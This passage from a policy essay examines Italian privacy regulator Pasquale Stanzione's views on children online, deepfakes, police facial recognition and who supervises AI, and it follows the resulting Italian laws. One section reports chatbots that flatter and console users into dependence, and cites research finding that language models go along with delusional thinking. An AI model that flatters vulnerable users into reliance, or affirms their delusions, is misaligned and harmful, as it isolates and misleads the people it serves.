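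The idea applies best to children. Parents usually know something about their child's friends and where they meet, but on social media a child can meet anyone with no adult nearby. Stanzione similarly worried that Replika, a product sold as a friend, could have a strong psychological effect on someone whose personality was still forming.

He supported these concerns with figures, most of them about crime:

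| Speech | Figure | Source he named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Cases handled by Italy's police centre against online child abuse rose by about 132 percent in 2020 | None beyond the centre itself |
| July 2021 | 68 percent of adolescents had witnessed cyberbullying in 2020 | Terre des Hommes, a children's charity |
| July 2023 | 264 of 430 cases of online grooming involved children under 13 | None; he had just cited the police centre |
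| July 2023 | Self-produced sexual images of minors in circulation worldwide were up 374 percent on pre-pandemic levels | None |

The grooming figure is the most useful for his argument because most social networks do not admit children under 13. If about six in ten known victims were younger than that, keeping young children off the platforms might have protected some of them. But the figure covers only cases that came to light, and he did not say how many began on social networks rather than in games or private messages.

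### Intimate images and deepfakes

Since late 2021, anyone aged 14 or over who fears that somebody will post intimate images of them without consent has been able to ask the Garante for help. The Garante must decide within 48 hours and can then order platforms to block the images in advance. A platform does this by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file and refusing any upload that produces the same code. Stanzione had explained the need for preventive action earlier in 2021, when he said that any later remedy, however quick, risks coming too late.

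In July 2024 he reported 299 requests for such blocks. A year later, Carli and Gagliardi reported 823 "reports" for 2024, almost three times as many as the year before, so "requests" and "reports" probably describe the same count. Garante Privacy recorded 854 in 2025. Some of the growth may have come from more people hearing about the procedure. The usual name for the problem, "revenge porn", is misleading because the most common type of case involved a stranger who threatened to publish the images unless the victim sent money or more images. Cases involving vengeful former partners were less common. Of the Garante's 65 criminal referrals in 2025, 54 concerned the sharing of sexual images without consent.

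Hashing works badly against deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of real people. The victim often has no copy to submit, and anyone with the software can make a new fake with a new code in seconds. In 2024 Stanzione discussed deepfakes mainly as a philosophical problem, saying that a technology able to imitate anyone leads us to undervalue each person's uniqueness.

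The Garante has since acted more directly. In 2025 it provisionally barred a British Virgin Islands company from using personal data in Clothoff, an app that makes fake nudes from pictures of clothed people. It also warned people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff on somebody else's face or voice, and reminded the providers to design their products lawfully. Warning users makes sense, since a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may not realise that it can be a crime, but a reminder is a weak measure for the companies that supply the tools.

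### Age checks and digital education

Stanzione's remedy has stayed nearly the same since 2021, when he called age verification "necessary, but not sufficient" and asked for digital education alongside it. He wanted adults to accompany children online "with discretion but also with attention", without depriving those over 14 of a social life that now takes place partly on the internet. In 2023 he again rejected a ban on social media, noting that social media had helped the women's movement in Iran.

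Reliable age checks create a privacy problem because everyone, including adults, has to show a document or have their face scanned. Asking for a date of birth collects little data, but children can lie. In 2023 Stanzione proposed that trusted third parties should confirm a user's age, without anyone building up a file on minors. The Garante was working on a code of conduct with AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. In 2025 AGCOM adopted a version of third-party age checks for pornography sites. The site does not learn who the visitor is, and the checker does not learn which site the person wants to visit.

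Even a perfect age check would address only some of the harms he names. It could keep a ten-year-old away from sexual chatbots and make it harder for strangers to reach young children. It would not stop a fifteen-year-old from filming a beating, or protect a girl from deepfakes, since she can be a victim without having an account anywhere. It also would not stop parents from "sharenting", or constantly posting pictures of their children, which some begin with the ultrasound scan. Garante Privacy has campaigned against this practice.

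This leaves much to education, which Stanzione now ranks above age checks. He has described the Garante's campaigns and its work with schools, but offered little evidence that they change how children behave.

### Teenagers and AI companions

On 15 July 2025 Stanzione spoke about young people who confide in chatbots. According to L'Indipendente, he said that at least one in six people aged 11 to 25 had asked a chatbot for advice as if it were a psychologist, and that one in three of these cases had led to dependence. The passage gives no source for these figures. He described an "infinite empathy" loop, in which the chatbot flatters, forgives and consoles, and the user comes to rely on it as a refuge from judgment. He said the user then withdraws from other people, who seem too complicated and not rewarding enough.

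This account of digital solitude is more convincing than the one he gave in 2023, because it explains how a product can isolate someone while seeming to keep them company. But loneliness can also lead children to chatbots. L'Indipendente cites a survey by Internet Matters, a British charity, in which 23 percent of vulnerable children who used chatbots said they had nobody else to talk to. These children were already lonely, and taking away the chatbot would not give them someone to talk to.

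Stanzione called for "the utmost rigour" on age verification and, "above all", for institutions and schools to work together on children's digital awareness. By his own figures, many of the people affected are adults, whom no age check would exclude. When Luka stopped its Replika chatbot from engaging in erotic role play in February 2023, adult users wrote online that they felt they had lost a partner. Part of the problem is how the chatbot behaves, and L'Indipendente mentions Stanford research which found that language models tend to go along with delusional thinking. A rule against designs that exploit loneliness would address this more directly than age checks. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social situation, but only if they distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, which is hard to prove for a product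 that people say they enjoy.

Lawmakers have meanwhile concentrated on age. Italy's AI bill required parental consent for children under 14, according to a summary by the Camera dei deputati (2025). France went further and banned social networks for children under 15, but the Constitutional Council struck down the ban on 14 August 2026, according to Sarzana (2026) in *Minori e social, la Francia inciampa sulla Costituzione*.

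Stanzione returned to the subject in late October 2026, at a hearing in the Chamber on the EU Kids Act, a proposed European regulation. imgpress' *Eu Kids Act, Stanzione* (2026) quotes him as welcoming age checks on social media so long as they collect only what is strictly necessary. He also said that parental controls must respect children's privacy and their growing ability to decide for themselves. A parent who reads a fifteen-year-old's conversations with a chatbot might discover a danger in time, but would also deprive the child of a private place to think.

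## What he asked of lawmakers and what followed

Italy now has laws on police facial recognition, the supervision of AI, and children's access to AI, all subjects Stanzione raised with Parliament. He got a specific law on facial recognition, but it permits something the Garante had stopped. Lawmakers did not adopt his position on supervision and took only part of his advice on children.

### Facial recognition by the police

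In 2021 the Interior Ministry wanted to use SARI Real Time, a camera system that would compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list of up to 10,000 people. The Garante gave a negative opinion that spring because no Italian law specifically allowed the police to do this, and the system would have to scan everyone who walked past to find a few people. The authority did not object to facial recognition as such. In 2018 it had accepted a related system that investigators use to search police photographs for a face they already have.

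Stanzione told the Senate in 2022 that the law must set limits when the police combine their powers with advanced technology. He said these limits must be tighter the more automated the decision is, because the system's output can lead to someone being deprived of their liberty. For similar reasons, the Garante had held that permission to wear body cameras did not include permission to run facial recognition on the footage.

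By then Parliament had suspended video surveillance with facial recognition in public places, in December 2021, which Stanzione welcomed as a general moratorium. Courts and prosecutors were exempt, and the police could still use the technology if the Garante first gave a favourable opinion. The moratorium therefore mostly stopped town councils and private companies. Ministers can normally ignore the Garante's advice, but here the Garante could veto police use. Parliament put the moratorium into a decree that otherwise loosened data protection by letting public bodies rely on administrative acts where they had previously needed a law or regulation. Stanzione criticised that change in the same speech.

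Parliament first set the moratorium to end in December 2023 and later moved the date to December 2025. The delay was meant to leave time for a proper law. A law covering the police arrived in September 2026. With or without a moratorium, the GDPR forbids shops and town councils to identify people by their faces except on narrow grounds.

In July 2023, Stanzione told the Chamber that the AI Act's ban covered facial recognition in public places, which was close to the position the European Parliament had adopted three weeks earlier. National governments wanted exceptions for the police, and the final text has three. Police may use live facial recognition in public to search for missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A court or an independent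 authority must approve each use in advance, except in emergencies. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk.

Each country decides whether to use these exceptions, so Italy could have kept live recognition illegal by passing no law, but the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali did not ask for that. In its opinion of 2 August 2024 on the government's AI bill, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe*, it asked for rules on when the police could use such systems and offered to approve each use itself. It cited its experience with automated decisions and noted that the police would have to notify it anyway. In May 2025 Stanzione again asked Parliament to name an approving body, but did not repeat the offer.

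The result was Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, in force since 30 September. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), police can identify people in real time in the cases the decree lists, with permission from the judicial authority. The decree also forbids building face databases by untargeted scraping of the web, as Clearview did. In June, the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, had promised that the system would not be a "Big Brother" (Briotti, *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). Leaving the decision to the courts is defensible, since they already authorise wiretaps and are used to urgent requests.

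Some critics of the draft were more worried about recorded images. Article 10 covered facial recognition on footage from places and events where public order is a concern. Paolucci's evidence to Parliament, *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), concentrated on this article. Another submission, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), asked Parliament to demand that the article be deleted entirely. It also called for drug trafficking to be taken off the list of crimes that justify live recognition. The police can search a football crowd after the match only if they have recorded everyone who came, which is close to what the Garante objected to in 2021. The adopted decree still has a provision on video surveillance at such places and events.

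Stanzione had mainly asked that Parliament, not a ministry, decide whether the police could scan crowds. Once Parliament had delegated the matter and the government had legislated, his original objection to live recognition no longer applied. He would now have to argue that particular uses are disproportionate, which is harder than pointing out that no law exists.

He had a similar partial success with phone records. In July 2021 the Garante asked that a judge approve each police request for them and that Parliament revise the limits on storage. The government gave judges that power and limited access to investigations of fairly serious crimes, but phone companies kept storing everybody's records. Stanzione told the Senate in 2022 that this would have to change after a new ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

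### Who should supervise AI

The AI Act requires each country to name a notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority oversees the organisations that certify high-risk systems, while market surveillance authorities check the systems and can order a company to withdraw them. Stanzione wanted the Garante to be Italy's supervisor. In 2022 he had mentioned a formal role for it under the Act, and on 25 March 2024 the Garante sent Parliament and the government a formal submission on the subject, about a month before the government presented its bill.

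In July 2024, Stanzione argued that the Garante would be the most coherent choice of supervisor under the AI Act. He gave three reasons. First, AI deeply affects fundamental rights in every field, as the Act recognises by requiring an assessment of a high-risk system's impact on those rights. Second, the Act already reserves immigration, law enforcement, justice and democratic processes to data protection authorities, because the people concerned are in a weak position that algorithms can make weaker. Third, rights need a supervisor that does not depend on the majority. Here he drew on Norberto Bobbio, who wrote about the "limits and aporias" of majority rule and called the rights of liberty a "frontier territory".

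The first premise is true of software that sifts job applicants, but much of the Act is product safety law covering AI in lifts, toys and medical devices, where a supervisor mostly needs engineers. The second premise could count against him, because European lawmakers considered which fields needed a data protection authority and left the others to each country.

Bobbio's point is stronger, because a government has an interest in how strictly its own systems are supervised. A new independent authority would meet this concern as well as the Garante would. The Garante is not entirely separate from majority politics, because Parliament elects its board, but ministers cannot give it orders.

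EU law had already settled the matter in Stanzione's favour for policing and border control, where the conflict of interest is clearest, but not for software that decides who receives or loses welfare benefits. That software is high-risk under the AI Act but falls outside the reserved fields. A system like SyRI would have been a better example for his argument than any he gave, because if Italy built one, a government agency would supervise it under the Act.

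The government chose two existing agencies to supervise AI. AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, promotes the digitisation of the public administration, and ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency, protects networks and public systems. The bill also gave them the job of promoting AI and a part in the national AI strategy. This arrangement has practical advantages because the agencies have technical staff, they can coordinate supervision with industrial policy, and the state does not have to set up a new body.

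Under the same arrangement, the agencies must both encourage an industry and police it. Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, raised a more basic objection at a Chamber hearing in July 2026. In *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull’atto del Governo n. 421* (Numerico, 2026), she called the two-agency system cumbersome and said neither agency was autonomous from the government. The prime minister appoints and can remove ACN's director.

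Other countries have taken different approaches. Spain created a dedicated AI agency in 2023 but attached it to a ministry, so it has the expertise without the independence Stanzione wanted. Germany's government proposed giving the role to its telecoms and energy regulator, which knows how to supervise companies but has less experience protecting individuals. In July 2024, the European Data Protection Board recommended that governments consider data protection authorities for most of the other high-risk uses too. The Board has an interest in the outcome, since its members would gain the powers.

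### From the bill to the decree

In August 2024 the Garante "took note" of the government's choice and focused on smaller requests. It wanted a seat on the committee that would coordinate the agencies, access to their files whenever personal data were involved, and a say in the national strategy. It also wanted the law to name it as supervisor in the fields the Act reserved to it. In May 2025, after the Senate had approved the bill, Stanzione told the Chamber that lawmakers had not taken up the authority's earlier remarks, and he repeated many of them.

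The bill had always exempted the intelligence services and ACN when they used AI for national security, and the Senate extended the exemption to some police work against organised crime. Stanzione did not oppose the extension and asked only that the special data protection rules for national security also apply to the police.

Law 132, passed in September 2025, named AgID and ACN as the national AI authorities and left the details to government decrees. By July 2026 Stanzione was saying that the Garante had missed out on the general role, and that giving it the role would have simplified matters and reduced paperwork. This argument is more modest than Bobbio's, but it is a good one, since an employer that uses AI to choose staff now answers to ACN under the AI Act and to the Garante under the GDPR.

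Garante Privacy approved the draft decree that month on four conditions. It wanted the power to issue guidelines in its own fields, which the draft gave to other authorities, and a clear reference to its usual procedure for fines, including where the money goes. It also wanted a part in the "sandbox", a scheme for testing new AI systems under official supervision, whenever a project used personal data. The last condition concerned liability for mistakes in certifying biometric systems. The Garante's new role could require it to certify some of those used by police and immigration authorities, and the draft did not say who would pay if it made a mistake. Stanzione preferred the state to be directly liable, instead of the authority taking out insurance. Neither he nor the opinion discussed the awkward position of an authority that has to supervise a system it has certified.

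The draft also provided no new funds, and Stanzione spoke of a "dramatic disproportion" between the Garante's staff and its growing list of tasks. Already short of staff, the Garante would have struggled with the much larger role he had asked for unless Parliament had funded it.

The government adopted the measure as Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, in force since 23 October. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026) describes a division of work that follows the draft:

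| Body | Main role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AgID | Oversees the organisations that certify AI systems |
| ACN | Supervises AI systems generally; contact point for the EU |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS | Supervise high-risk systems in banking, financial markets and insurance |
| Garante | Supervises high-risk systems in the reserved fields, such as policing, borders and justice |

The AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office, not any of these bodies, the main supervisor of the general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. The Garante would not have gained that role even if lawmakers had done what Stanzione asked.

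The decree did respond to one of Stanzione's older concerns, the management of workers by algorithm. Under the draft, employers could not leave hiring or dismissal decisions to a machine alone. A person with real authority had to make them, and the worker could ask for an intelligible explanation of AI's role. Stanzione wanted the same protection for evaluations of workers, which would matter to delivery riders because their ratings can lose them work long before anyone considers dismissal.

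The government has adopted his language more readily than his proposals. The 2024 bill already promised an "anthropocentric" use of AI, and Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), which announced the two draft decrees, called for an "ethical and humanistic vision". Stanzione and the government could share that vision and still disagree about who should supervise AI.

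### Self-harm and the age of fourteen

In 2023 Stanzione proposed extending the Garante's rapid procedure for blocking intimate images to content that incites self-harm. Such content is just as urgent to block, but the procedure suits it less well. People who fear the spread of an intimate picture usually know which picture it is, but a parent can seldom identify in advance the video that will harm a child. As with deepfakes, blocking one file would not stop the next. Someone would also have to decide within 48 hours whether the content incites self-harm or is a teenager's account of their own recovery.

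Quick removal after a complaint would be more workable. Italy has had such a procedure for cyberbullying since 2017. A child of 14 or over, or a parent, can ask a site to remove the material and turn to the Garante if the site fails to act within 48 hours. Law 132 did not take up Stanzione's proposal. Instead, it made harming someone by spreading deepfakes of them without consent a crime punishable by one to five years in prison. This may deter some people, but it does not give a teenager a way to get a deepfake taken down the same day.

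Stanzione also wanted the law to settle the age at which minors may use online services on their own. Italy's privacy code lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from age 14, but they generally cannot validly agree to its terms of use until 18.

Law 132 settled the question only for AI. Its article 4, in the text published by Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 can use AI technologies. From 14, minors can consent for themselves to the use of their data. In August 2024, the Garante had asked for the article to refer to the age in the privacy code instead of stating 14, because bills to change that age were already before Parliament. It had also asked for the article to require adequate age checks.

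Lawmakers made neither change. If Parliament raises the age in the privacy code, the age in the AI law will remain 14 unless Parliament amends that law too. The lack of age checks matters more, because requiring a parent's consent does not protect a twelve-year-old who can claim to be an adult. Stanzione had asked for the checks again in May 2025, citing the vulnerability of minors and how pervasive these systems could become.

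One of the bills, backed by members of both the governing majority and the opposition, proposed a minimum age of 15 for social media accounts. Italy would then have different minimum ages for social media and chatbots, although many services now combine the two. The proposed EU Kids Act could make the rules more consistent because, as a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state.

Lawmakers have also acted on digital education, the remedy Stanzione ranks first. The draft of Decree 179 included lessons for students on the responsible use of AI and a training plan to help teachers limit the effects of social media on children's well-being. The rule against new spending also applied to these measures.
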